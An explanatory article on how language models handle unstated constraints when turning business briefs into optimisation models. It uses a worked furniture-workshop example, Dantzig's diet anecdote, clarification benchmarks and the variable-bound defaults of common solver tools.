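# Unstated constraints when language models turn business problems into optimisation models

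## What business descriptions leave unstated, and why

Mathematical optimisation is a family of methods for finding the best plan that a set of limits allows. Before a computer can search for that plan, someone has to translate the brief, a description of the problem in ordinary words, into mathematics. This has long been a job for specialists in operations research, the discipline that applies mathematics to planning and logistics. In *Enhancing Decision Making Through the Integration of Large Language Models*, Wasserkrug, Boussioux and colleagues credit optimisation with more efficient food deliveries by the United Nations and better radiotherapy for cancer patients. They also point out that most decision-makers have neither the skills nor access to a specialist, and they want large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to take over the translation.

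A long-standing difficulty in translating business problems into optimisation models is that businesses rarely write down every limit an acceptable plan must respect. An unstated constraint is such a limit that the brief does not mention.

### The parts of an optimisation model

An optimisation model has decision variables, which are the quantities somebody gets to choose. It has an objective, a formula to make as large or as small as possible. And it has constraints, the conditions that rule plans out. Take an invented brief from a small furniture workshop:

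> We make benches and cabinets. A bench earns us 300 euros and takes 4 hours. A cabinet earns 500 euros and takes 7 hours. We have 47 hours and room for 9 items a week. How many of each should we make?

Write x for the number of benches and y for the number of cabinets per week, and the brief becomes:

```
maximise    300x + 500y
subject to  4x + 7y ≤ 47    (hours)
            x + y ≤ 9       (room)
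```

A plan that meets every constraint is feasible. Four benches and four cabinets make a feasible plan, which takes 44 hours and eight places and earns 3,200 euros. Two benches and six cabinets do not, because they would take 50 hours. If no plan meets every constraint, the model itself is infeasible. This would happen if the workshop had also promised a dealer ten items a week, because x + y ≥ 10 contradicts x + y ≤ 9. A model is unbounded if its objective can grow without end, as income would here without the two constraints above. No workshop has infinite income, so an unbounded model must be missing a limit. But a model that gives a finite answer can also lack many of the limits that matter.

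A constraint is binding when the best plan meets it exactly, so that loosening it could improve the result. If the best plan fills all nine places, a tenth might be worth paying for, but adding one would not increase earnings if the plan already left a place empty.

The objective and both constraints here are linear, meaning that each multiplies the variables by fixed numbers and adds up the results. Linear models whose variables can take fractional values are comparatively easy to solve, and efficient algorithms exist for them. Requiring some variables to be whole numbers, a requirement called integrality, turns the model into an integer or mixed-integer one. These models are much harder to solve in general, and no known method is fast on every large case. In practice, people give the finished model, of either kind, to a solver, a program such as Gurobi or CPLEX that looks for the best feasible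 plan. The same business problem can usually be written as a mathematical model in several ways, each called a formulation.

The solver uses only the lines it is given. The workshop's owner never said that the number of benches cannot be negative or that every cabinet must be whole, and the best plan for the two lines above includes fractions of furniture. She also did not say whether she can sell nine items a week, whether she has already promised some of them, or whether she has the timber to make them. She did not say whether the 47 hours are worked by one joiner or two part-timers, or what legal limits apply. It is also unclear whether she would accept a week with no cabinets.

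### Dantzig's diets

The best-known case of this sort predates language models by some seventy years. In 1947 George Dantzig devised the simplex method for solving linear models and needed a problem to test it on. He used one that the economist George Stigler had posed in 1945, which was to find the cheapest diet that would keep a person healthy. Stigler had nine nutritional requirements and the prices of 77 foods but no proper method, and he got the cost down to $39.93 a year. Nine clerks with desk calculators then spent about 120 working days applying the simplex method to his data and reached $39.69.

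Stigler deliberately left palatability, variety and the prestige of foods out of his diets, and said so. *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (Conversable Economist, 2025) reproduces passages in which he remarked that professional dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much as his because dieticians allow for these things. He also wrote of his own diets that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone".

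In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) describes leaving limits out of a model without noticing. In the early 1950s, after his doctor told him to lose weight, he rebuilt the diet model for himself with data on more than 500 foods and a limit of 1,500 calories a day. The new objective was to maximise fullness, which he measured as the weight of a food minus the weight of the water in it. The diet the computer produced on the first evening included 500 gallons of vinegar, though his wife Anne found the rest a bit weird but conceivable.

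The vinegar result came from a wrong number. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar's water content as zero, so the model counted every gallon as nearly four kilograms of filling solids. The answer was finite, so some limit in the model, perhaps the calorie ceiling, must have capped the amount. Dantzig dealt with the problem by deciding that vinegar was not a food.

The next day's diet called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four of them in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. The model had no limit on salt. When he called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements didn't include one, the doctor said there was no need because "most people had enough sense not to consume too much". Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, and he claims this is how upper bounds on variables came into linear programming. The computer then recommended two pounds of bran a day and, after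 he capped the bran, two pounds of blackstrap molasses. Anne then put him on a diet of her own, which used some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

He was writing nearly forty years later and for comic effect, so the quantities may not be exact, but the sequence is believable. Each new limit only moved the answer to the next food without one. No human cook would use anywhere near 200 bouillon cubes, so nobody had needed to state a maximum. A solver goes to the edge of whatever the model permits, where people have no practice in stating rules. The textbook version of the problem now allows for such limits. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, a teaching page, describes nutritional requirements as typically having a maximum as well as a minimum, and adds limits on servings as an option to improve the menu.

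### Four kinds of unstated constraint

In a solver, the doctor's salt limit, a statutory rest period and a shop's habit of keeping spare stock would each be one more line of arithmetic. But they come from different sources, which affects who could supply them and who could change them. The examples below all come from the invented workshop.

| Kind | What sets the limit | Who can change it | Examples |
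|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed constraint | What the quantities are | Nobody | The number of benches cannot be negative; finished cabinets come in whole units |
| External rule | A law, regulation, contract or collective agreement | Legislators, or the other party to the agreement | A legal minimum of rest between shifts; a contract to supply a dealer with two benches a week |
| Operating policy | A choice of the organisation | The owner | Keep two finished benches in reserve; never let a regular customer wait more than a week |
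| Local fact | How this particular site works | Whoever can change the site | There are clamps for only three cabinets at a time; the one person who can hang cabinet doors is away on Fridays |

Researchers leave out entailed constraints on purpose because they are so widely taken for granted. *FrontierOR* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing language models on 180 tasks from the operations research literature. Its task descriptions omit what it calls common-sense properties, such as the non-negativity of physical quantities and the integrality of yes-or-no decisions, unless a reader could not infer them from the business context. The grading program still checks these properties, so a language model has to supply them unprompted, which most people would think fair.

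Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with finding out what clients need, has long distinguished external rules from operating policies. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) separates the regulations that people in a field have to follow from the business rules that describe or constrain how the field works. The workshop's 47 hours could be a legal maximum, the owner's decision to close at four on Fridays, or the most the one joiner can manage, and the constraint in the model would be 4x + 7y ≤ 47 in each case. The difference matters if the constraint is binding and the owner would like to earn more, because she can change her closing time but not the law.

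Operating policies are the unstated constraints that an outsider can least safely guess, because a sensible business might choose either option. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, give the example of a production plan with a demand of 1,000 units. That figure alone doesn't determine whether the firm must meet the demand exactly or may deliver some of it late. A brief about a courier's route may also not mention whether the courier has to return to the starting point, and the two answers give different constraints.

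Local facts get little attention in this literature, probably because the people who write test problems have no site to visit. The closest example is in *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026). A production planner reports the factory's regular working hours but forgets that overtime is already on the schedule. The correct solution to the resulting model is to pay an outside firm for orders that the factory could have made itself. Most omissions make a model too permissive, but this one made it too strict because the missing fact would have loosened a limit. A plan that is too strict is harder to notice, since everything in it can be done.

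Real problems have more of these limits than textbook ones. *OPT-Engine* (2026), another benchmark, makes this point about operational and regulatory requirements. It also reports that language models became substantially less accurate when even simple constraints were added to its test problems. Those constraints were stated in the text, and unstated ones are presumably at least as hard.

### Missing numbers and ambiguous sentences

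People tend to use "incomplete" for three different defects in a brief, and the remedies differ.

If the workshop's owner had written that her hours are limited but that she would have to look up the figure, the description would be missing a number. The modeller could still write 4x + 7y ≤ H and would know to ask her for H. A number can also be doubtful, as in the budget of "approximately 80" that She et al. discuss. "Approximately" signals that 80 may be wrong, but not whether the true figure could be 100. An unstated constraint gives the modeller no such signal. The owner's description doesn't mention clamps, so the model has no blank where the clamp constraint should be.

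An ambiguous sentence appears in the description but can be read in more than one way. "Room for 9 items a week" might mean that nine finished pieces can leave the workshop each week, or that the floor holds nine at once, including last week's half-built cabinets. Ferrari and colleagues define ambiguity in an interview as a customer saying something that the analyst, who has to write down the requirements, either misunderstands or cannot make sense of.

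The three overlap. In the 1,000 units example, the number is present and the sentence is clear, but nobody has stated the rule about late delivery. Not every limit needs its own sentence. As Ge and colleagues note, a brief that mentions 15,000 available production hours already implies a ceiling on production, so that ceiling does not count as missing.

Their formal test compares the models that would result from every plausible way of completing the brief. The brief passes, meaning it is complete enough to formulate, if all those models have the same structure, that is, the same variables, constraints and objective. Changing the workshop's hours from 47 to 45 doesn't alter the structure but may change the plan a good deal, so passing the test does not make the numbers right. A brief can also leave non-negativity unstated and pass, since no plausible completion has the workshop making minus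 two benches. It fails if it leaves the spare stock unstated, because only some workshops keep one and the plausible completions therefore differ in structure.

### Why people leave constraints out

People describing a business problem leave constraints out mostly because conversation works that way. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013), in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, describe tacit knowledge as a normal convenience of everyday talk that spares people from spelling everything out, provided that both sides share whatever goes unsaid. Dantzig's doctor relied on this when he assumed that his reader would know how food tastes.

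Some evidence comes from Ferrari and colleagues (2016), who simulated 34 interviews in which one analyst met customers who wanted new software. Eleven of the customers were experts in fields such as health care, agronomy and art history, and seven were software engineers. The researchers collected 232 remarks that the analyst had found ambiguous and asked what each one had brought to light. With the field experts, 61% of the cases revealed unspoken knowledge about the field. For example, one customer's request made sense only after the analyst learned that some municipalities fine people who recycle badly. With the software engineers that share was 12%, and most of what came out was instead a requirement that the customer had assumed was already understood. The researchers judged their own interviews and say the figures are not an empirical validation, so the percentages should not carry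 much weight. Still, the pattern is consistent with people leaving out what seems obvious to them.

According to the same work, a confusing remark is useful because it makes the analyst ask a question. No question arises when the analyst picks a wrong reading that happens to fit everything else, or when the customer never says anything connected with the hidden knowledge. Most unstated constraints in a written brief are probably of the second kind, as in the workshop's brief, which contains nothing confusing.

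Another reason is that people who run businesses do not know what a model needs. Wasserkrug and colleagues describe the modeller as thinking in mathematical formulations while the decision-maker talks in terms of the business, so the two usually need several rounds to get the model right. Their example, based on a real case, is a company choosing where to put hubs at which drivers can park and rent a bicycle. The company wants as many users and as few kilometres driven in the city as possible, but its description includes no budget or maximum number of hubs. Under a literal reading of this description, the best plan is to build a hub everywhere. Any manager would know that this is silly, but a manager has no particular reason to know that the model needs an explicit limit. She and colleagues also cite plain forgetting, as with the planner's overtime.

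Some expertise is also very hard to put into words. The usual source for this idea is the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *TACIT*, start from a similar premise and try to recover missing rules from the corrections that planners make to finished plans. Zappavigna (2007) disagreed with Polanyi. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, she argued that people do express what they know, through grammatical patterns they are not aware of using, and she piloted an interview method for drawing it out. The disagreement may matter less for constraints, because many of them seem quite easy to state once a bad plan turns up. Dantzig could not have listed his limits in advance, but after one sip he could state the one on bouillon cubes.

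A few limits go unstated because the person describing the problem does not know them. One customer whom Ferrari and colleagues interviewed was a mechanical engineer who bought components for his institution. He said a recent norm required him to show that each component was the best deal on the market, so he had to ask every seller for an offer. The analyst thought this was impossible and pressed him until it became clear that he did not know what the norm required. More questions would not have helped, and somebody would have had to look up the norm or ask a colleague who had read it.

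## Deciding whether to fill in a gap, state an assumption or ask

A modeller, whether a person or a language model, who notices a gap in a brief can fill it and carry on, fill it and tell the client, or ask before continuing. Asking about everything would avoid wrong guesses, but the workshop's owner would soon stop answering questions as obvious as whether she can sell half a cabinet. Filling every gap and carrying on leads to silent assumptions, which are values or rules that the modeller adopts for unstated matters without telling anyone. A sensible approach is to list the gaps, check which ones the brief already settles, estimate how much harm a wrong guess about each of the others could do, and then choose among the three options for each.

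### Listing the gaps

The four kinds of unstated constraint make a usable checklist for finding gaps, which has to happen before anyone can weigh them. For the workshop, the checklist might turn up the need to make whole units (entailed), a dealer's contract for two benches a week and the legal limits on working time (external rules), a reserve of two finished benches (an operating policy), and a limit on how many cabinets local buyers will take (a local fact).

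*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) calls a task ambiguous if some solutions that satisfy the stated requirements would be unacceptable to the person who set it. Almost every business brief is ambiguous by this definition, so later steps have to determine which gaps to fill in, which to cover with a stated assumption and which to ask about.

Noticing what is missing from a problem is a separate skill from solving the complete version. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave language models problems that lacked exactly one necessary fact and asked them to pick the right question from a list. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the missing fact was how many she had at the start. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 80% on school mathematics but only 40–50% on logic and planning puzzles, and they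 often picked the wrong question for puzzles whose complete versions they could solve. On the planning puzzles they also seldom chose "not sure". Those models and their scores are long out of date, but a good record on complete problems is still weak evidence that a model will spot an incomplete one.

### Whether the brief settles a gap

The completeness test of Ge and colleagues, which a whole brief passes if every plausible completion gives a model with the same structure, can be written in symbols. Let P be everything the client has said so far, B(P) the set of plausible ways to complete it, and φ(P, c) the structure of the model that results from completion c. The brief is formulation-complete if and only if

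```
|{ φ(P, c) : c ∈ B(P) }| = 1
```

The workshop's brief fails the test because it doesn't say whether there is a contract with the dealer. A contract would add a third constraint, x ≥ 2, to the model's existing two. Once the owner answers, the modeller adds her answer to P and applies the test again.

Nobody can write out B(P) in full, and a modeller with enough imagination could find a reason to fail any brief. Ge and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their benchmark, OR-Clarify, by hiding known facts from complete problems. A modeller with a real client has no list of the missing facts and has to decide what counts as plausible.

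She and colleagues test one issue at a time. Their set S(d) contains every specification of the problem that is consistent with the description d. Writing r(s) for the correction that specification s implies, the issue is recoverable if

```
S(d) ≠ ∅   and   r(s) = r(s′) for all s, s′ in S(d)
```

A description is source-sufficient if all its issues are recoverable. Suppose the owner had written that she has "about 40 hours" and, further down, that her joiner works ten hours a day from Monday to Thursday and seven on Friday. The schedule adds up to 47 hours, so only one correction fits and the error is recoverable. Without the schedule, it would not be. In the brief she actually wrote, the whole-unit requirement is recoverable, because selling two-thirds of a cabinet contradicts what a cabinet is. The dealer's contract is not recoverable, because the text is equally consistent with there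 being no contract.

She and her colleagues accept as evidence the text itself, necessary relations between the parts of a model, and objective facts about the world, but not convention. Even if most delivery rounds end at the depot, that doesn't settle whether this courier returns there. Excluding convention matters particularly for language models because they learn from what is usual. Kobalczyk and colleagues warn that a model trained towards the average user's preferences is likely to go wrong when a particular user's preferences differ.

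The two tests can disagree. A brief that lacked only the number of hours would be formulation-complete, but the number would not be recoverable.

### What a wrong guess would cost

The modeller can fill in a gap when the brief makes the answer clear. For other gaps, the modeller needs a rough idea of how much damage a wrong guess would do, and can often get it from the optimisation model itself.

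The workshop's best plan in whole units is three benches and five cabinets, which takes exactly 47 hours and earns 3,400 euros. Suppose the modeller assumes that everything sells, but local buyers take only four cabinets a week. The best plan is then six benches and three cabinets, which earns 3,300 euros. An owner who follows the first plan sells three benches and four cabinets for 2,900 euros and has a cabinet left over. If that cabinet is worth nothing to her, the wrong assumption costs her 400 euros a week, or 2,000 if five weeks pass before anyone changes the plan.

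Call the chance that the default is wrong p, the loss if it is wrong L, and the cost of asking c, which includes the owner's time and the delay. Using the default loses p × L on average and asking loses c, so the modeller should

```
ask if   p × L > c
```

If a guess has a 10% chance of being wrong, a wrong guess loses 2,000 euros and asking costs 50 euros, the expected loss from guessing is 200 euros and the modeller should ask. If the owner had mentioned that her cabinets always sell before they are finished, the chance might be nearer 0.1%. The expected loss would then be 2 euros, and the question would not be worth asking. The break-even chance is c / L, which is 2.5% here. Judging whether p is below that threshold is often easier than estimating p itself.

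This is a simple case of the value of information, an idea from 1960s decision theory. A piece of information is worth as much as the improvement it makes to the decision. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from the same idea, and *Act or Clarify* (2026) uses a related one, expected regret, to study when people act and when they ask.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give a general rule for when to ask. Their program, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might want, simulate the user's answers to a question and score the actions that would follow. It asks only if the value of asking, after a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting at once. On simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's hidden preferences,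 against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also scored about six points higher than a program that always asked. A language model played the user in the question-answering tests, and none of the tasks involved optimisation models, so the results are better evidence for the general rule than for any particular figure in business planning.

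Kobalczyk and colleagues instead score a question by how much uncertainty its answer should remove, minus a penalty for asking it. The ideal yes-or-no question then splits the remaining possibilities in half. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that such a score ignores what the uncertainty is about. This objection seems right for optimisation. For example, the benches may be equally likely to be oak or pine, but if both woods cost the same, the answer doesn't change the plan.

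#### When stating the assumption is enough

REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could easily correct a finished answer, which supports filling a gap and stating the assumption. Suppose the modeller writes above the plan that it assumes every cabinet sells. If the owner would catch a wrong assumption nine times in ten, and changing the plan at that stage costs 100 euros, the expected loss is 0.1 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 2,000) = 29 euros, less than the 50 euros a question costs. If she would catch it only half the time, the expected loss is 105 euros and asking is better. Stating an assumption is therefore worth very little if nobody reads it, for example because it is on page six of an appendix, or if the person who reads it lacks the authority to change it.

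The wording of an assumption also matters. Ge and colleagues count an assumption as silent if the language model treats an unconfirmed value as established, even in its closing summary, where anyone can read it. For example, the language model makes a silent assumption if it writes, without having checked, that all routes return to the depot, but not if it lists the return to the depot as an open point.

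For the workshop, the choices might come out like this:

| Gap | Does the brief settle it? | If the guess is wrong | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benches and cabinets | Yes | The plan includes fractions of furniture | Fill in |
| A contract for two benches a week | No | Nothing for now, as the plan already has three benches | Assume there is none and say so |
| Buyers take at most four cabinets a week | No | 400 euros a week | Ask |
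| Two reserve benches that take up two of the nine places | No | The plan has eight items for seven places | Ask |
| Legal limits on working time | No | The plan may be illegal | Look up the rule and ask who works the hours |

#### Letting the solver estimate the loss

*SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) automates the estimate for missing numbers. Its program has a language model translate the brief into solver code, marks every number in the code that is not in the brief, varies each one and solves the model again. It ranks its questions partly by how much the result changes. The researchers hid important numbers in 1,723 textbook-style problems from seven collections and had a simulated user reveal them on request. Depending on the collection, the program found the correct optimal value in 5.6% to 34.2% of cases without questions and in 27.0% to 87.6% with them. It needed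 1.4 to 5.7 questions on average.

The ranking made almost no difference. Average accuracy was 66.4% with it and 66.1% without, and Sadeghi and colleagues switched it off by default. One likely reason is that the program could ask up to thirty questions, enough to cover nearly every gap in any order. Another is that they had hidden only numbers that mattered. Ranking could still help when a client will answer only two questions, but the experiment doesn't test that. The choice of language model mattered far more. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as translator, accuracy on a set of industrial problems fell from 64.3% to 9.5%, because supplying the right number cannot repair an optimisation model with the wrong structure.

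The loss from a wrong guess can also differ from the change in the optimal value. In the workshop, the ceiling on cabinet sales lowers the best income by 100 euros, from 3,400 to 3,300, but an owner who plans without it loses 400. To find the loss, the modeller has to calculate what the plan made under the wrong guess would earn under the right one.

### Where the cost rule breaks down

The rule measures every error by its expected loss, p × L. If breaking a rest-time law carries a small fine and inspectors rarely come, p × L can be tiny, and the rule would then favour guessing. A business that means to obey the law needs to find out what it says, whatever the value of p × L, and the same holds for any plan that could injure someone.

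Often nobody knows p. A language model can state a probability if asked, but that is another guess unless someone has checked its estimates against outcomes. The break-even chance is still useful when the losses are large, because few people would claim to be 97.5% sure of a stranger's stock policy. More thinking time does not seem to help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked fewer questions at higher reasoning effort, apparently because they spent the extra effort polishing the answer.

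Gaps also interact. The dealer's contract seemed not to matter because the best plan already met it with three benches. But if two reserve benches occupy two of the nine places, the best plan becomes one bench and six cabinets, which breaks the contract. With both limits in the model, the best plan is two benches and five cabinets, which earns 3,100 euros. The modeller should therefore redo the estimates after every answer, as Sadeghi and colleagues' program does.

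### An experiment with flawed descriptions

AMAO provides the most detailed test so far of whether language models can tell which gaps they can fill and which they must ask about. The system divides the work among several language-model agents. The first rewrites the description and corrects what looks wrong. A verifier then reads the original description and decides whether it contained enough information for the corrections. If it did not, a repair agent questions the user and passes anything still unresolved to a human. Two other agents write the optimisation model and the code.

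To create test problems, the researchers took problems from three existing collections and had a language model retell each one as an unreliable client might. The model could use nine characters (such as a careless stakeholder or an aggressive planner), eight ways of sounding unsure and eight types of error, and it aimed for three errors in each description. Most of the error types are misstatements, such as a wrong number, a reversed limit, a confusion of weeks with months or a preference presented as a firm rule. Only two are omissions by nature, namely a missing constraint and an account from someone who sees just part of the operation. These two types produced 247 of the 744 facts that users would later have to supply, about a third, so the results apply more to misstated constraints than to unstated ones.

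The test set had 414 descriptions with 1,128 confirmed errors. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 533 of the errors as recoverable from the text and 595 as unrecoverable. Of the 414 descriptions, 323 (78%) had at least one unrecoverable error and so counted as lacking information. That share is high largely because about three errors were put into each description, so it is not an estimate of the rate in real briefs.

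The table gives the share of errors that the first agent repaired and the share of descriptions for which the final program came within about 1% of the correct optimal value. Both figures are from before the user was asked any questions.

| Language model | Errors repaired | Correct optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ordinary prompt | 43.3% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in AMAO | 67.5% | 45.1% |
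| GPT-5.1 in AMAO | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in AMAO | 71.6% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-32B in AMAO, before tuning | 43.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B in AMAO, after tuning | 86.8% | 60.4% |

Errors in the descriptions cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy in all three collections, from 89% on the original problems to 45% on the flawed versions in the first, from 84% to 41% in the second and from 58% to 49% in the third. Tuning helped a great deal, but the tuned model had been trained on descriptions from the same generator, with the same characters and error types, so its lead over the off-the-shelf models would probably shrink with real clients.

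The tuned model repaired 94.0% of the recoverable errors and 80.4% of the unrecoverable ones, for which the text did not determine the answer. Many of the latter repairs must have been lucky or conventional guesses. Conventional guesses are often right on textbook problems, but they would be wrong more often for a firm with unusual habits. Even on these textbook problems, the tuned model failed on about 20% of the unrecoverable errors and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 39%. Both rates are far above the 2.5% at which asking a 50-euro question to avoid a 2,000-euro loss breaks even.

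The verifier, GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, flagged 286 of the 323 descriptions that lacked information (88.5%), but passed only 57 of the 91 complete ones. Of the 94 descriptions it passed, 37 lacked information and should have gone back to the user. In one collection, NLP4LP, 19 of the 26 it passed lacked information.

For silent omissions, the verifier's instructions matter more than its scores. It was told to judge the contradictions and uncertainty expressed in a description, and not to reject the description for leaving out details if nothing in the text disputes them or signals that they are missing. The workshop's brief contains no hedges or contradictions, so a verifier that followed these instructions would presumably pass the brief, even though the brief fails Ge and colleagues' test.

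Asking questions helped. A simulated user answered up to five rounds of questions, sometimes with partial, outdated or conflicting information. The repair agent produced a fully correct description in 1,465 of the 1,615 cases where that was possible. It got 97.9% of the individual facts right, so many of the failures came from damaging other parts of the description while rewriting it. Combining the recorded results of the separate stages gave an estimate that questions raised the share of correct optimal values from 47.1% to 73.2%, with the tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as the first agent. The test conditions were favourable, because the questions came from a prepared list, the user followed a script, and GPT-5.5 both repaired the descriptions and judged the repairs.

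With a perfect verifier, the estimate was 76.8%, or 15 more correct solutions. Asking about every description would presumably have done as well if needless questions do no harm, which the researchers also assume. Compared with asking every time, the actual verifier would then have saved 94 conversations but produced 15 fewer correct solutions, so it saves money only if a wrong plan costs less than about six conversations. At 50 euros a conversation, that is roughly 300 euros, less than the workshop would lose in one week by overestimating its cabinet sales.

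## Non-negative quantities, whole units and physical balances

The workshop's two entailed constraints, whole units and no negative quantities, take one line together:

```
x, y ≥ 0 and whole
```

Many models also need physical balances, which are equations that stop goods from appearing out of nowhere. Non-negativity, whole-unit and balance constraints are not hard to write. Modellers go wrong by leaving them out, or by requiring non-negative or whole values for quantities that can be negative or fractional.

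### Whole units

Without the whole-unit requirement, the workshop's best plan is 5.33 benches and 3.67 cabinets a week, and rounding these numbers does not give the best plan in whole units.

| Plan | Benches | Cabinets | Hours (max. 47) | Items (max. 9) | Income (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best with fractions | 5.33 | 3.67 | 47 | 9 | 3,433 |
| Rounded to the nearest unit | 5 | 4 | 48 | 9 | Not feasible |
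| Rounded down | 5 | 3 | 41 | 8 | 3,000 |
| Benches up, cabinets down | 6 | 3 | 45 | 9 | 3,300 |
| Best in whole units | 3 | 5 | 47 | 8 | 3,400 |

Rounding down costs the owner 400 euros a week, and no way of rounding the two numbers gives three benches and five cabinets. The fractional model is still useful. *What is the Best Way to Do Something?* (2025), a tutorial on discrete optimisation, calls it a relaxation of the whole-number model. Dropping the whole-number requirement removes no plans, so no whole-unit plan can earn more than 3,433 euros. Income from whole benches and cabinets comes in multiples of 100 euros, so the owner can earn at most 3,400. This proves that the last plan in the table is the best. Solvers use upper limits like this to rule out large groups of plans without trying each one.

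A well-known school question raises the same issue by asking how many 36-seat buses an army needs to carry 1,128 soldiers. The division gives 31.33, and the answer is 32, because 31 buses would leave 12 soldiers behind. Fewer than a quarter of the 13-year-olds who got this question in a US national assessment in the early 1980s answered 32, although most did the division correctly. The constraint is 36b ≥ 1,128, where b, the number of buses, is whole. Rounding up works here because there is a single minimum to meet. The workshop has two competing maximums, so the modeller has to put the whole-unit requirement into the model and let the solver find the plan.

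Yes-or-no decisions need a variable that can only be 0 or 1. Otherwise, the solution to a problem of choosing warehouse sites may include opening "half a warehouse", an example from *OptArgus* (2026), which describes a system for detecting errors in optimisation models written by language models. Bouscary and colleagues found wrong variable types easy to repair.

#### Quantities that need not be whole

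Quantities such as litres of varnish and tonnes of sand can be fractional. A staffing level of two and a half joiners may also be sensible if one of them works half-time, but a roster for a particular morning must treat each person as either present or absent. At very large volumes, requiring whole numbers makes little practical difference, because a plan for 1,204,318.6 screws can be rounded down with no noticeable loss.

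Adding the whole-number requirement anyway makes a model harder to solve. Most of the tasks in *FrontierOR* involve whole-number decisions. On 471 of its 900 large reference problems, Gurobi had found a feasible plan after an hour but had not proved that it was the best.

Even the workshop's fractions make sense as weekly averages. Over three weeks they come to 16 benches and 11 cabinets, which take 141 hours and 27 places, exactly three weeks' worth of each. If the joiner can leave a half-built cabinet over the weekend, and both limits only have to hold on average, the owner earns 10,300 euros in three weeks instead of 10,200. So x must be whole if it stands for the number of benches finished this week, but not if it stands for the average number per week.

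### Negative quantities

If the modeller removes x, y ≥ 0 from the fractional model, nothing happens. The best plan is still 5.33 benches and 3.67 cabinets. But if a cabinet earned 600 euros instead of 500, the same omission would make the model unbounded. The reason is a change to the plan that removes seven benches and adds four cabinets, which in mathematical terms is the direction (−7, 4):

```
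hours                         4(−7) + 7(4)     =     0
places                          −7  +  4       =    −3
income, cabinets at 500     300(−7) + 500(4)   =  −100
income, cabinets at 600     300(−7) + 600(4)   =  +300
```

If the number of benches can fall below zero, a solver can repeat the change without limit, because it needs no extra hours and frees three places. In effect, each bench below zero gives the joiner four more hours for cabinets. At 600 euros a cabinet, each repetition adds 300 euros, so income has no upper limit. The change raises income only if a cabinet sells for more than 525 euros, and at 500 euros each repetition loses 100 euros.

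It is also possible to show that no other combination of negative quantities pays at 500 euros. For every plan, negative or not,

```
300x + 500y = 66⅔ (4x + 7y) + 33⅓ (x + y)
```

The first bracket is the number of hours, at most 47, and the second is the number of places, at most 9, so income cannot exceed 66⅔ × 47 + 33⅓ × 9 = 3,433 euros.

An unbounded result at least gives a warning, as AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell note in *OptiMUS* (2024), their paper on an early system of the same name that uses language models to write optimisation models. At 500 euros a cabinet there is no warning, so the workshop could use the faulty model for years until it raised its prices.

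### What modelling tools assume

A programmer who creates a variable without any options may or may not get non-negativity with it, depending on the tool. These are the defaults in four that people often use from Python:

| Tool | Lowest value by default | To change it | Whole numbers by default? | To require them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, `addVar()` | 0 | `lb=-GRB.INFINITY` | No | `vtype=GRB.INTEGER` |
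| SciPy, `linprog` | 0 | `bounds=(None, None)` | No | `integrality=1` |
| PuLP, `LpVariable("x")` | No limit | `lowBound=0` | No | `cat="Integer"` |
| CVXPY, `Variable()` | No limit | Add `x >= 0` | No | `integer=True` |

Suppose a language model translates the workshop's two constraints line by line and sets no options. With cabinets at 600 euros, the Gurobi and SciPy versions give no benches, 6.71 cabinets and 4,029 euros, while the PuLP and CVXPY versions are unbounded. With cabinets at the original 500 euros, all four agree, so a test at that figure would not reveal the difference.

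*NLData2Opt* (2026), a benchmark, follows a common convention by defining every variable in its general model as non-negative. Someone who copies only the main constraints from a model like that into PuLP loses the non-negativity limit.

Language models also make the opposite mistake, restricting a variable to non-negative values when the problem allows negative ones. *OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves small language models at formulation, partly by giving them written hints about recurring errors. One hint covers a case where the language model left such variables at the solver's default minimum of zero, apparently because it treated the default as unbounded. The easiest protection is to write out the bounds and type of every variable, even where they match the default.

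#### When a quantity may be negative

A net transfer from one shop to another is negative when goods go the other way. A short position, in which an investor sells borrowed shares, is a negative holding. Stock can also be negative if the modeller uses negative values to represent a backlog, meaning orders the firm has accepted but not yet delivered.

Suppose a dealer orders seven cabinets for this week and four for next week, and the workshop starts with none in stock. It can make at most six in a week, because seven would take 49 hours. Let y₁ and y₂ be the cabinets made in each week and s₁ and s₂ the stock at the end of it:

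```
s₁ = 0  + y₁ − 7
s₂ = s₁ + y₂ − 4
```

The model is infeasible if s₁ cannot be negative, but if it can, the workshop makes six cabinets and then five, and delivers one a week late. A programmer who creates s₁ without setting any options gets the infeasible model in Gurobi and the late delivery in PuLP. Ge and colleagues' example of the 1,000 units showed that whether a firm may deliver late is an operating policy, but here the choice of software would decide it without anyone noticing. PuLP's default would also let s₂ be negative, so the model would not require the workshop to deliver any cabinets.

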